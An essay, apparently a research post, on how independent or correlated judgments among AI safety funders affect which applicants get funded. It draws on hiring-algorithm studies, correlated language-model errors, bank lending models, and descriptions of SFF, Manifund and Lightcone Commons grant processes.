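Hiring data can show what happens over many applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* followed 3.4 million people who applied for jobs between 2018 and 2022 at 156 employers, all of which used screening software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees and a set of random players. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average.

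Different employers usually had different models, but an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application she made during that time. Similarly, two funders that consult the same referee rely on the same evidence, even if they weigh it differently.

The software rejected 10% of people who applied for four jobs from all four, and 4% of people who applied for ten jobs from all ten. If every job had the average rejection rate of 42% and the decisions were independent, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline using each job's own rejection rate. However many jobs people applied for, more of them were rejected from every one than this baseline predicted. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so the 4% figure represents about 20 people.

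Some of this excess would appear even if the models' errors were independent, and it grows with the number of evaluators. For ten funders like those in the example with 1,000 applicants, all ten would reject about 20% of the pool under this kind of baseline, compared with about 31% if their errors were independent.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, most of which probably didn't share a screening vendor. The proportion of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among applicants with four applications, for example, 29% got no response from any employer, compared with a predicted 33%.

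The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing. That removed most of the differences in quality that employers could have agreed on, whereas the pymetrics applicants were real people who varied in ability. Some of the gap between the two datasets may therefore come from the applicants, and the experiment doesn't show that human evaluators err independently when they judge real people.

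The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with every available model, which would be almost impossible with human evaluators. This produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model, and the least successful got recommendations from 52, or about 11%.

No one in the sample was overlooked by all the models, but people would have had to apply widely to benefit from this. In a simulation limited to jobs related to those each person had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An alignment researcher who needs $50,000 can currently apply directly to about five funders, so she may not be able to reach an evaluator who would recognise her work, even if one exists.

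### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors more directly, using tasks with known answers. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

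These percentages don't translate directly into the correlation between two funders' decisions. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a funder can misjudge a strong applicant only by rejecting her, so two funders that misjudge her make the same mistake. The relevant measure for grants is how often both funders misjudge the same applicants.

In a third, more relevant dataset, twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs by hand. They treated each model's difference from the human rating as its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. That probably overstates the true correlation, because if the human rating of a résumé was too high, every model that rated it correctly would appear to have made the same error.

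More accurate models had more correlated errors in all three datasets, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of grantmakers, making each one more skilled wouldn't make their remaining mistakes more independent. But the newest models in the résumé test date from late 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. When all the firms used the same model, they rejected the same 75%. Using different models helped most applicants, although the models had much in common. Some of the 20% without interviews may have been poor candidates.

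The result gives funders who screen applications with AI a reason to use different models from one another. It doesn't estimate how much human grantmakers' errors coincide today, because the simulated firms had no human readers, interviews or references.

### Jobs, film awards and grants

In both sets of screening decisions, simulated or real, a rejection by one employer didn't free a place at another. Hedden and Raghavan argue that places do open up this way in actual job markets, but they acknowledge that film awards are different. Every awards show could choose the same actor, so a common ranking would leave more actors without an award.

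Grants fall somewhere between the two. An independent researcher who gets $50,000 usually stops looking for funding, which leaves money for the next person. An organisation can take money from several funders, as eleven recipients did from SFF and Lightspeed in 2023. If funders then ranked applicants the same way, a few organisations would get more of the money and more applicants would get nothing. SFF reduced this problem by taking Lightspeed's grants into account before setting its own. Funders can therefore help unfunded applicants by telling each other which grants they have made, even though sharing information about rejections can hurt those applicants.

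Kim and colleagues also simulated the job market with a fixed number of places. Applicants with the highest human ratings did worst when every firm used the same model. They did best when the firms used the latest models from different companies, which were more accurate than randomly chosen models but also more alike. Similarly, a less skilled new funder with unusual opinions may find fewer strong applicants than a highly skilled one who resembles the existing funders.

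Applying widely also helped less when firms ranked people more similarly. When firms ranked people at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all the firms used the same model, she was only about twice as likely.

When there are very many independent evaluators, the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. Hedden and Raghavan describe results by Peng and Garg for markets in which a candidate gets an offer if any firm's score is high enough. If extreme scoring errors are rare, adding firms eventually ensures that only the best candidates get jobs. If they are common enough, a candidate's highest score mostly reflects luck, and strong and weak candidates end up with the same chance of a job. A field with many independent funders could have the second problem if grantmakers occasionally overrated weak projects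 by a wide margin.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage from a common ranking. In one model they discuss, where firms can choose between shared and independent methods, the total value of their hires is never less than half of the best possible. Losing half would still be a large loss in a field that depends on a few exceptional successes, and funders face less competitive pressure than firms.

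They are more convinced by a different objection to monoculture, that it may lead to too little experimentation. In their example, people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates, and everyone picks the one with the better record so far. If they all see the same record, a few unlucky early results can make everyone abandon the better option, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Separate groups that keep their own records are more likely, between them, to find out which option is better.

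Funders could abandon a promising research agenda in the same way. If they all learned that its first three projects had failed and drew the same conclusion, no later project would have a chance to succeed.

The objection also held up in a simulation of hiring with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. Firms that started with separate information chose better people over time than firms that shared equally limited information, and they produced better evidence about who was good. Firms that pooled everyone's separate information chose even better people and learned roughly as much. Funders could get some of this benefit by forming judgments separately and then sharing them. However, the simulation assumed that every firm learned the results of every hire after each round, while alignment funders get results slowly and may disagree about what they mean.

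### What repeated reviews can't detect

Peer reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, but different models from one vendor reject the same people more often than chance would predict. One reason for the difference is that human judgments are noisy, while an algorithm gives much the same answer each time it receives the same information. Replacing human readers with similar models could make funding decisions more consistent, but it could also remove some of the luck that gives rejected applicants a second chance.

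If alignment grantmakers are about as noisy as conference reviewers, even a second funder with the same worldview would support some strong applicants whom the first had missed. The NeurIPS results probably overestimate how many, because the two NeurIPS committees worked separately, while alignment funders may know each other, consult the same referees and hear about earlier rejections.

Panels can share a bias even when their agreement is low. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate physically attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. Two panels of such managers could disagree about most candidates because of noise and still both underrate those with non-native accents. Adding a third panel of similar managers wouldn't reveal the bias.

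The example with 1,000 applicants shows that a blind spot can be completely invisible in the data. Suppose 100 of the 900 applicants who look weak are actually strong, but each funder judges them exactly as it judges weak applicants and accepts 10% of them. The next table compares this case with the original one, assuming independent decisions within each group.

| | Original example | With 100 hidden strong applicants |
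|---|---|---|
| Both funders accept | 45 | 45 |
| Only one accepts | 210 | 210 |
| Both reject | 745 | 745 |
| Strong applicants whom both reject | 16 of 100 | 97 of 200 |

In both cases, the funders disagree on 21% of applicants. No statistic calculated from their decisions alone could show whether they had missed 16 strong applicants or 97.

If two funders shared a blind spot that kept them from ever accepting certain strong applicants, their disagreement rate would fall only slightly. In the earlier example, where two like-minded funders could not recognise 25 of the 100 strong applicants, they would disagree on 18.6% of the pool instead of 21%. An experiment the size of the 2014 NeurIPS test has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect that difference.

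A better test would add a panel with a different worldview. Suppose its blind spot covers 25 other strong applicants, as in the earlier example. It would disagree with a panel of existing funders on 56 of the 100 strong applicants, while two panels of existing funders would disagree on 24. In the full pool, the disagreement rates would be 22% and 19%, because disagreements about weak applicants would hide most of this difference.

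The difference would be easier to see on a shortlist. Each side could nominate proposals it considered promising, and panels from both sides could score all of them. If half of a shortlist of 100 were strong and the same acceptance rates applied, panels with different worldviews would disagree on about 37 proposals, compared with 21 for two like-minded panels. That gap would show that worldview affects decisions. To find out which side was right, someone would still have to fund some of the disputed proposals.

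## Ways to add independent decisions

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. He was writing about philanthropy in several fields, including AI safety. The question had become practical because shareholders in AI companies expected to have far more money to give away. Lewars wrote of a possible windfall of more than $37 billion. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gave a figure of $40 billion a year and said it depended on two stock market listings. One of them, Anthropic's, had taken place by late November.

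### The case for a second Coefficient Giving

Lewars tests for concentration by asking whether another funder could become a group's main supporter if the present one left. In AI safety, he thinks, the answer is often no. He gives five reasons to worry about this:

- One programme officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a group survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan.
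- Every grantmaker has blind spots, and colleagues in one organisation are less likely to correct them than people working separately.
- A scandal or financial collapse at the main funder would hurt everyone at once, as the collapse of FTX did on a smaller scale.
- A funder organised to assess $100 million grants is rarely good at assessing $100,000 ones, which need quicker decisions and carry different risks.
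- Smaller funders tend to follow the largest one's view of which causes and groups deserve attention.

Lewars also argues that large funders have limited capacity, a point that doesn't depend on Coefficient making mistakes. Coefficient gave away more than $1 billion in the previous year across all its causes, and GiveWell, which specialises in global health, gave $418 million. He doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year, so the two together could give about $2.8 billion, and any money beyond that would go unused.

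Coefficient called for more funders in October 2025. It said that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This is a reason to want more outside money but not necessarily more outside judgment, since a donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations adds no independent decision.

Lewars concedes that new foundations might poach Coefficient's staff, or hire from the same circle and end up with the same views. He replies that there is plenty of talent elsewhere, citing the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This reply is stronger for global health than for alignment, where few people outside the field have experience judging technical proposals. He also admits that less experienced funders would probably make worse grants at first, and that his advisory work and small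 global health fund give him a stake in the argument.

New foundations could share a source of money as well as a pool of staff. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. If he is right, a foundation funded with Anthropic shares would protect an applicant against Coefficient's misjudgments but not against a crash, because all of these funders might then cut their budgets at the same time.

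### The same number of grants

Lewars's two worlds contain the same amount of money, so a fair test keeps the number of grants constant. A single funder makes 150 grants in the example with 1,000 applicants, 100 of them strong, so the cut-offs in every arrangement should yield about 150. As before, the noise in the readers' scores is independent and normally distributed.

The last column of the table covers a strong applicant whom only one of the two readers can recognise as strong. The other scores her as if she were weak. With one reader, her chance is 35%, the average of 60% and 10%, because she is equally likely to get either reader.

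| Arrangement | Strong funded | Weak funded | Chance for a strong applicant only one reader can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, one reader | 60 | 90 | 35% |
| Two funders, either can make the grant | 69 | 81 | 47% |
| One funder, average of two readers' scores | 78 | 72 | 37% |
| One funder, both readers must approve | 71 | 79 | 25% |

As Lewars says, two independent funders do better than one, finding about 9 more strong applicants. But one funder that averages two independent readers' scores does better still, as in the earlier comparison. Even if both readers must approve, the funder finds 71 strong applicants, provided that each reader sets a very low bar and approves 30% of weak applicants. So having a second judgment again matters more than which funder pays for it.

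Averaging the readers' scores does best because it uses more of what they know. If an applicant falls just short with one reader and impresses the other, both scores count. A separate funder sees only its own score, so it can't tell whether the applicant narrowly missed the other funder's cutoff or fell far below it.

Averaging loses its advantage over two funders with independent errors if the readers influence each other enough to raise the correlation between their errors above about 0.4. If the correlation is 0.5 under both methods, averaging finds 67 strong applicants and two separate funders find 64. Lewars's concession about hiring therefore matters a great deal, because two foundations whose staff think that much alike would find only 4 more strong applicants than a single funder, less than half of the original improvement.

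Averaging also makes funding less likely for applicants who divide opinion, as the last column shows. It remains the better method overall until about 60 of the 100 strong applicants have strengths that only one of the two readers can recognise. A funder who has both scores could do better than a plain average by investigating wide disagreements, since one reader may understand something the other doesn't.

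Two funders can lose part of their advantage by funding the same people. If each made 75 grants without telling the other, about 18 people would get two grants, and the number of strong applicants funded would fall from 69 to 65. The funders could prevent this by telling each other which grants they had made.

Funders' arrangements differ in who can approve a grant, who can stop it and who knows what the others think.

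| Arrangement | Who can approve alone | Who can stop a grant | Who sees whose opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | Any regrantor, within a budget | No other regrantor | Proposals and many comments are public |
| SFF speculation grants | Any Speculator, within a budget | No other Speculator | Recommenders later review the same applicants |
| SFF's S-process | Any recommender the funder trusts with money | The funder, in the final adjustments | Recommenders discuss applicants and revise their numbers |
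| Lightcone Commons round | Any funder, or an evaluator to whom a funder defers | No other funder or evaluator | Everyone sees the evaluators' rankings by default |
| Champion rule | Any member of the committee | Nobody, if the leaders keep to the rule | Colleagues usually discuss the case |

### Regrantors at Manifund

Manifund's regranting is the simplest of these. A person or group posts a public proposal, a regrantor who likes it commits money from a personal budget, and others can add more. For small grants this is a polyarchy, because one regrantor can fund a proposal even if twelve others think it is poor.

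One person's decision can largely determine how much a group receives through regranting, as it did for Apart Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety research. Apart appealed for money in 2025, when its funding was about to run out in June. Manifund lists $115,000 from four regrantors, out of $135,000 that the appeal raised. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of it, and two of the others gave $10,000 and $5,000.

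Public proposals make it easy to find applicants whom others have passed over, but they also make opinions less independent. A regrantor who arrives late can see who has already given and read their reasons. A proposal may look weak just because it has had no donations after several weeks, even if few people have read it. grantmaking.ai has the same problem on a larger scale. *Open Thread 441* describes it as a public repository of AI safety funding opportunities where people can share evaluations and donors can coordinate. The shared evaluations would be more useful to donors if each reviewer scored a project before reading the others' evaluations, and the site published the scores together.

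### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

SFF combines several kinds of decision. An application first goes to the Speculators, who can make grants between the main rounds. Approval by any one of the roughly 40 Speculators guarantees the applicant a place in the next round, so this stage is lenient. Recommenders can also admit an application directly, but they rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Most recommenders therefore won't consider an applicant who hasn't passed the first stage.

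Each recommender then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a researcher employed, while the next $100,000 pays for an assistant she could do without. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money he would like each of them to direct. Software uses the curves to simulate the grants. In the simulation, the recommenders take turns giving the next dollar to the applicant for whom their own curves show it would be most valuable. The recommenders then discuss the results, change their curves and run the simulation again. Finally, the funder adjusts the amounts.

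One enthusiastic recommender can fund an applicant whom the others consider worthless, as long as the funder trusts that recommender with enough money. Averaging everyone's opinions would often leave such an applicant with nothing. In 2025, SFF used both methods. Its twelve real recommenders directed $30.8 million, and a simulated one, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves were the average of theirs, directed $3.6 million.

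The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that year shows how the two methods differ. Of 88 grants, 33 had money from the recommenders of only one of the three tracks, for a total of about $5.5 million. The average recommender added money to 3 of those 33 grants and to 28 of the 55 with support from at least two tracks. Its largest addition, $676,000, went to FAR.AI, which had received between $10,000 and $170,000 from each track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PIBBSS, a research group that draws on the study of biological and social systems, each received more than $1 million from the Freedom Track's three recommenders and nothing from the average recommender.

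Some of these zeros probably occur because one track has already given the group all the money it can use, so the next dollar is worth little on everyone else's curve, even if they think highly of the group. Each track also contains several people, so one track's support may reflect more than one opinion. But one would expect this pattern if averaging favours applicants whom many people like moderately.

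SFF also relies on outside donors through matching pledges, in which it promises to match what an applicant raises elsewhere, up to a limit. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025. Applicants chose whether to seek them, and those who did got a boost in the calculation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got 87% of its recommendation in this form, and PIBBSS got 98%. This part of the funding is closer to a hierarchy, because somebody else must also decide to give. The added requirement is mild, since many small donors can meet it without a second foundation's approval. Still, both groups depended largely on one track's recommenders, and they had to find support elsewhere before they could collect most of the money.

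Speculation grants are paid out before the recommenders have decided. In 2025, seven of the listed recipients had already received a total of $590,000 more than the recommenders later thought they should get. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 from Speculators and got a final recommendation of $85,000. Secure AI Project had received $520,000 and got a recommendation of $383,000. These cases show that Speculators make decisions the later process would not have made, but they don't show which side was right. The list leaves out any applicant who got a speculation grant and then no recommendation, which would be the clearest disagreement.

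The recommenders' independence depends partly on how much time they have. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that nobody could seriously investigate all the promising applications, even by working more than the required hours, so recommenders had to rely heavily on heuristics. In 2026 his round had more than 200 applications, and SFF expected about 30 hours of work, which is at most about nine minutes per application. With so little time, a recommender will often depend on a group's reputation or a colleague's notes, and two recommenders who do so may make the same mistake.

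Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants through his blog Astral Codex Ten, announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate applications to SFF's 2026 main round. A researcher whom ACX Grants had turned down could therefore be assessed by him again at SFF, where he was one of several recommenders.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund also has a committee, set up in 2024, that makes grants on its own initiative without waiting for applications. This could help a strong researcher who has stopped applying, but only if someone on the committee has heard of her.

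### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons uses much of the same software but gives nobody the final say over everyone's money. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund. Funders can rank projects too, or rank evaluators and let the evaluators choose. If two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets for the round.

Suppose one funder has a budget of $3 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another has $1 million and wants to give the same project up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, with the larger funder paying $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Each pays $75,000 in total, and the project gets the full $150,000 that the smaller funder wanted, despite the larger funder's lower opinion of it.

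No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make. A funder can withdraw its own money until the final amounts are fixed. Lightcone Commons can refuse to handle a payment through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly. For approving grants, this arrangement is closer to a pure polyarchy than the S-process is, because in the S-process the funder makes the final adjustments.

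The evaluators form their opinions less independently. Oliver Habryka selects all of them except those whom funders bring. If he overlooks a quality that good evaluators need, many of the people he chooses may lack it. A shared screening team reads and labels every application before the evaluators see it. By default, everyone on the platform sees the evaluators' rankings, and Lightcone Commons encourages the evaluators to publish their reasons and argue about them. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the applications are also visible by default to all funders, evaluators and direct grantors (people with a budget for making grants between rounds).

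Some of this sharing is useful, because averaging works only if someone can compare the opinions. But if a respected evaluator publishes first, the others may adjust their opinions to match. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, which rewards them for winning funders' trust. They could do that by finding good projects that others miss, or by agreeing with what funders already believe.

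Evaluators don't have to read every application, and none is guaranteed a thorough reading. Mowshowitz said he would by default leave out projects outside his main interests. People who judge only what they understand should make fewer errors, but an unusual project may fall outside everyone's interests and receive few judgments, even if the platform has many evaluators.

Direct grantors have a further reason to agree with the others. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to the same project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Over many rounds, a grantor who gets back 80 cents of every dollar can give away five times the original budget, compared with 1.25 times for one who gets back 20 cents. The rule lets grantors who are good at predicting the round's decisions give more, and it spares grantees a three-month wait. It also reduces the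 influence of a grantor who is right about people the evaluators can't recognise. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to make up part of the loss for grants that nearly succeeded in the round, but this doesn't help a grantor whose choices nobody else liked. A funder who wants that kind of grantor would have to renew the budget regardless of the round's decisions.

Lightcone Commons had decided its first-round grants by mid-November 2026. Its decisions on applications imported from other funders could show how often a new set of evaluators chose someone an earlier funder had rejected. The comparison would have to exclude applications the earlier funder never finished assessing, including any the LTFF left open when it closed.

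### A single champion inside one funder

A large funder could adopt a champion rule, which lets one committee member approve a project even if every colleague would reject it. This could provide part of the benefit of independent decisions without giving anyone else money to distribute. Malenko and colleagues have studied the rule in venture capital, where investors also expect most of their returns to come from a few exceptional successes.

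On the LTFF's old scale from −5 to +5, a project that three managers score +5, −1 and −1 averages +1, the same as a project that all three score +1. A committee that averages scores treats the two projects alike. A champion rule instead funds the first because one manager believes strongly in it, and may leave the second unfunded because nobody does.

In the comparison with 150 grants, two readers under a champion rule find 69 strong applicants, the same as two independent funders with one reader each. An applicant whom only one reader can recognise also has the same 47% chance of being funded in both cases. Based on these numbers alone, a funder should average readers' scores for ordinary applicants and keep the champion rule for those who divide its staff. It could let each grantmaker approve a few projects a year without anyone else's agreement. A limit makes people save this right for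 cases they feel strongly about, and it stops the total from growing each time the funder hires.

The rule helps most when the readers have different worldviews. In the earlier example, the two funders' blind spots covered different groups of 25 among the 100 strong applicants. They would fund 88 of the 100 if either could approve an applicant, but 32 if both had to. Lowering the bar couldn't raise the 32 above 50, because each of the other 50 applicants falls in one funder's blind spot.

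A champion has less freedom than a separate funder. The organisation's leaders have to keep a firm commitment not to intervene, which Sah and Stiglitz thought necessary, and this is hardest when a grant looks embarrassing. A champion also spends the same donor's money under the same restrictions, and may hesitate to use the right against a manager who will decide on promotions. Separate funders avoid that pressure, though people in a small field may still worry about a future employer's opinion.

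### Missed applicants whom someone else funded

The strongest evidence that independent funders are useful would be a list of applicants whom one funder rejected on the merits, another funded, and a neutral judge later found to be strong. No such list seems to exist for alignment, and the known cases fail to meet these criteria for different reasons.

In the clearest recorded reversal, FTX funded at least one of the policy groups that the LTFF had rejected before 2022. The account comes from a critic of the LTFF, who doesn't say what the group achieved. The other well-known examples don't begin with a recorded rejection. Timaeus was a new group with no earlier funding when Manifund's regrantors supported it. Apart Research was short of money, but that doesn't mean a funder had misjudged it.

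Lightcone Infrastructure, the earlier example of a group that has trouble raising money from the usual funders, was among SFF's larger recipients in 2025, with a recommendation of $1.3 million. Some funders evidently wouldn't support it and others did, so having a variety of funders mattered to its survival. That doesn't show whether the funders who stayed away were mistaken, and a regrantor who admires the organisation can't settle it.

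A second funder can also support applicants whom the first one judged correctly but couldn't afford to fund. ACX Grants received 654 applications in its 2025 round and funded 42. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, many of the other 612 had great ideas that the programme turned down because it lacked the money, couldn't assess them in enough depth or had a conflict of interest. The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022 because money had become scarcer, and calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It might have rejected a similar applicant in 2023 while still thinking well of her project, and she would then have needed only more money, even from a donor who shared all of the LTFF's opinions.

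The FTX Future Fund gave regrantors budgets in 2022, but FTX collapsed that year, which makes the programme hard to learn from. Some grantees lost money they had counted on, so a project's failure may be due more to the collapse than to the regrantor's judgment. The regrantors also had no time to learn from their results.

Lists of successful grants are weak evidence of a funder's skill. Suppose that 2% of grants become outstanding successes even if the funder chooses at random from a reasonable pool. A programme that makes 100 such grants has an 87% chance of at least one outstanding success. A skilled programme with a 6% success rate has a chance of nearly 100%, so hearing about one outstanding success barely helps to tell the two apart. The total number is far more informative, because the skilled programme has a 56% chance of six or more outstanding successes, while the random one has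 a chance of less than 2%.

Manifund publishes its regrantors' grants, so an outsider could count the failures as well as the successes. Showing that regranting recovers talent that other funders missed would be harder. For each grant, someone would need to know whether another funder had already considered the project, why it declined, and whether it would have funded it later anyway. Applicants know some of this when they apply, so a funder could ask them which other funders had rejected them, withhold the answers from its evaluators until they had made their decisions, and publish the totals along with the results of all the grants.

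## What additional funders cost

Each additional funder in a polyarchy chooses from people whom other funders have already turned down. Because those funders had some skill, the remaining applicants are worse on average, which economists call adverse selection. The table continues the example with 1,000 applicants. It assumes that everyone rejected applies to the next funder, that funders are equally skilled, and that their errors are independent.

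| Funder | Applications | Strong share of applications | Strong grants | Weak grants | Strong share of grants | Applications read per strong grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 17 |
| Second | 850 | 4.7% | 24 | 81 | 23% | 35 |
| Third | 745 | about 2% | 10 | 73 | 12% | 78 |
| Fourth | 663 | about 1% | 4 | 66 | 6% | 173 |

A donor comparing the first and third funders' results would probably think the third had poor judgment, although the two funders differ only in who applied to them.

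Existing funders also give a smaller share of their grants to strong applicants when another funder is added. If half of the applicants start with each of two funders, each funder gets 500 new applications and 425 that the other has rejected. Strong applicants then make up 7.6% of each pool and receive 33% of each funder's grants, compared with 40% when there is only one funder.

The second funder's pool also depends on which rejected applicants give up. If half of the strong ones take other jobs and all the weak ones keep applying, only 2.4% of the second funder's applicants are strong. If half of the weak ones give up and all the strong ones keep applying, the share is 9%, almost as high as in the original pool.

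### Banks that test the same borrowers

Most of the evidence on adverse selection comes from lending. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that each give loan applicants an imperfect, independent test. With more banks, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower is less creditworthy. A bank can attract better borrowers by offering a lower interest rate than its competitors. Grantmakers don't charge interest, but a grantmaker who replies within a week may similarly attract strong applicants before they go elsewhere.

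Shaffer (1997) argues in *The Winner's Curse in Banking* that new banks have an additional problem because they receive applications from a backlog of people whom existing banks rejected in earlier years. In data on US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995, banks in their third to sixth years wrote off loans at roughly double the usual rate. Inexperience could also explain this, though Shaffer thinks it unlikely because regulators require new banks to hire experienced managers.

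A new alignment funder could have the same experience. Suppose the second of the two funders above opens after the first has operated alone for two years, and everyone the first has rejected applies to the second. Strong applicants submit 5.7% of the 2,625 applications in the new funder's first round, compared with 7.6% in later rounds. A disappointing first round is therefore a poor guide to the funder's future results. But that round is also its best opportunity to find strong applicants whom the first funder missed, because the backlog contains 80 of them.

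Banks can avoid adverse selection by all using the same credit score. Their errors are then correlated, which protects later lenders from bad borrowers whom other banks rejected, but also denies a second chance to good borrowers rejected by mistake. Shaffer calculates that 20 banks with independent tests, each 90% accurate, would have the same loss rate as 20 banks sharing a test that was 53% accurate. With 20 independent chances, about 88% of bad borrowers eventually get a loan. However, the shared test would deny loans to 47% of good borrowers, while almost none would be rejected by all 20 independent tests.

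More recent evidence supports Broecker's prediction. In *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets*, Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026) studied US corporate loans of more than $1 million, using banks' confidential estimates of default risk. In counties with more banks, borrowers were riskier, and total lending and interest rates were higher. Six additional banks were associated with interest rates 0.07 percentage points higher, a small difference compared with the average margin of about 1.5 points.

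Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that after regulators made lending more expensive for the largest banks in 2016, interest rates and estimated default risks fell in counties where those banks had been more active. One explanation is that other lenders could infer less about a borrower from a rejection once they knew that the large banks were cutting back. Likewise, funders can infer less about an applicant from a rejection by a funder they know has run out of money.

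Freixas, Hurkens and colleagues (2004), in *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening*, added the costs of applying and of testing applicants to Broecker's model and found that social welfare falls as more banks become active. They assume that a firm that passes one bank's test and fails another's isn't worth a loan. Under that assumption, a second screen also makes results worse in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

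Grants may not satisfy that assumption. A bank gets back at most its loan plus interest, however successful the borrower becomes, while a charitable funder counts the whole benefit. Shaffer notes that society could gain from risky projects on which banks lose money. He found that household income grew faster in cities with more banks, although his data can't show that the additional lending caused it.

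### What the first funder may have known

Linch, who worked part-time as a grantmaker for the LTFF, wrote in 2023 that if a fairly well-known project has no funding, other funders may already have investigated it and found a problem that they can't discuss. He gave anonymous examples, some combined or altered to protect applicants, and said that other funders or private donors later supported many of the projects.

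- An academic proposed what sounded like a new line of research. A respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was already common there.
- Several applicants had received an earlier grant and produced either mediocre results or none, without explaining why.
- Another funder reported serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a field where mistakes could be costly.
- Linch investigated rumours about one applicant and found enough concerns about the person's integrity to advise against a grant. As examples of such concerns, he mentioned plagiarism and faked data.

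A second funder that read only the proposals could have missed all of these problems, even if it was as skilled as the LTFF. Here, the first funder's decision reflects information that isn't in the application.

Some donors had the opposite misunderstanding. They told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so, and they could pay sooner. The manager checked and found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects, so the donors had accidentally given those applicants a second chance when they only meant to save them time.

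Linch's examples also include evidence against too much caution. He had minor concerns about one applicant's history and started to investigate, but another funder made the grant first, apparently without the same checks. He later became reasonably sure none of his worries had come true. In another case, he rejected an applicant from an academic tradition that is rare in AI safety. An acquaintance in the same general field had said the applicant's published work lacked rigour, but didn't know the applicant's particular subfield. It's unclear whether the rejection was correct or reflected a blind spot.

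Linch chose the cases on the list partly because they involved possible harm, so they aren't a representative sample. Linch said that most rejected projects just didn't seem worth the money, a judgment a second funder can make for itself.

He also explained why the LTFF didn't publish its reasons for rejecting people:

- Some of the information was private.
- Explanations took time to write and could look like an attack on someone with less power.
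- Other funders might give too much weight to what was a subjective judgment, and then copy one another.
- Good applicants might stay away if they risked public criticism.

Other funders could still have asked in private, but Linch said that they often didn't, and applicants didn't always mention earlier rejections.

### Wasted grants and harmful ones

Most weak grants only waste money and a year of the grantee's time. A harmful grant does further damage, for example by speeding up dangerous AI capabilities. Linch described one application that used the language of safety but that he and his colleagues couldn't distinguish from ordinary capabilities research.

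Even rare harm can raise the gain that strong grants must produce. If one of the second funder's 81 weak grants did damage equal to the value of 50 grants, the total loss would rise from 81 grants to 130. To offset that loss, each strong grant would have to produce a gain of about 5.4 times its size, instead of about 3.4 times.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains where such harm is most likely to go unchecked. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it to the next stage of testing, because many later checks exist to catch problems. Armstrong worries more about extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three. By the same reasoning, a funder can be fairly relaxed about an unpromising theory paper, because other researchers can ignore it, but should be more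 careful with a project that would publish a dangerous technique, since nobody can withdraw the information afterwards.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead when any one of several actors can launch it alone, because the decision then depends on whoever is most optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen even if everyone is well-intentioned and unbiased.

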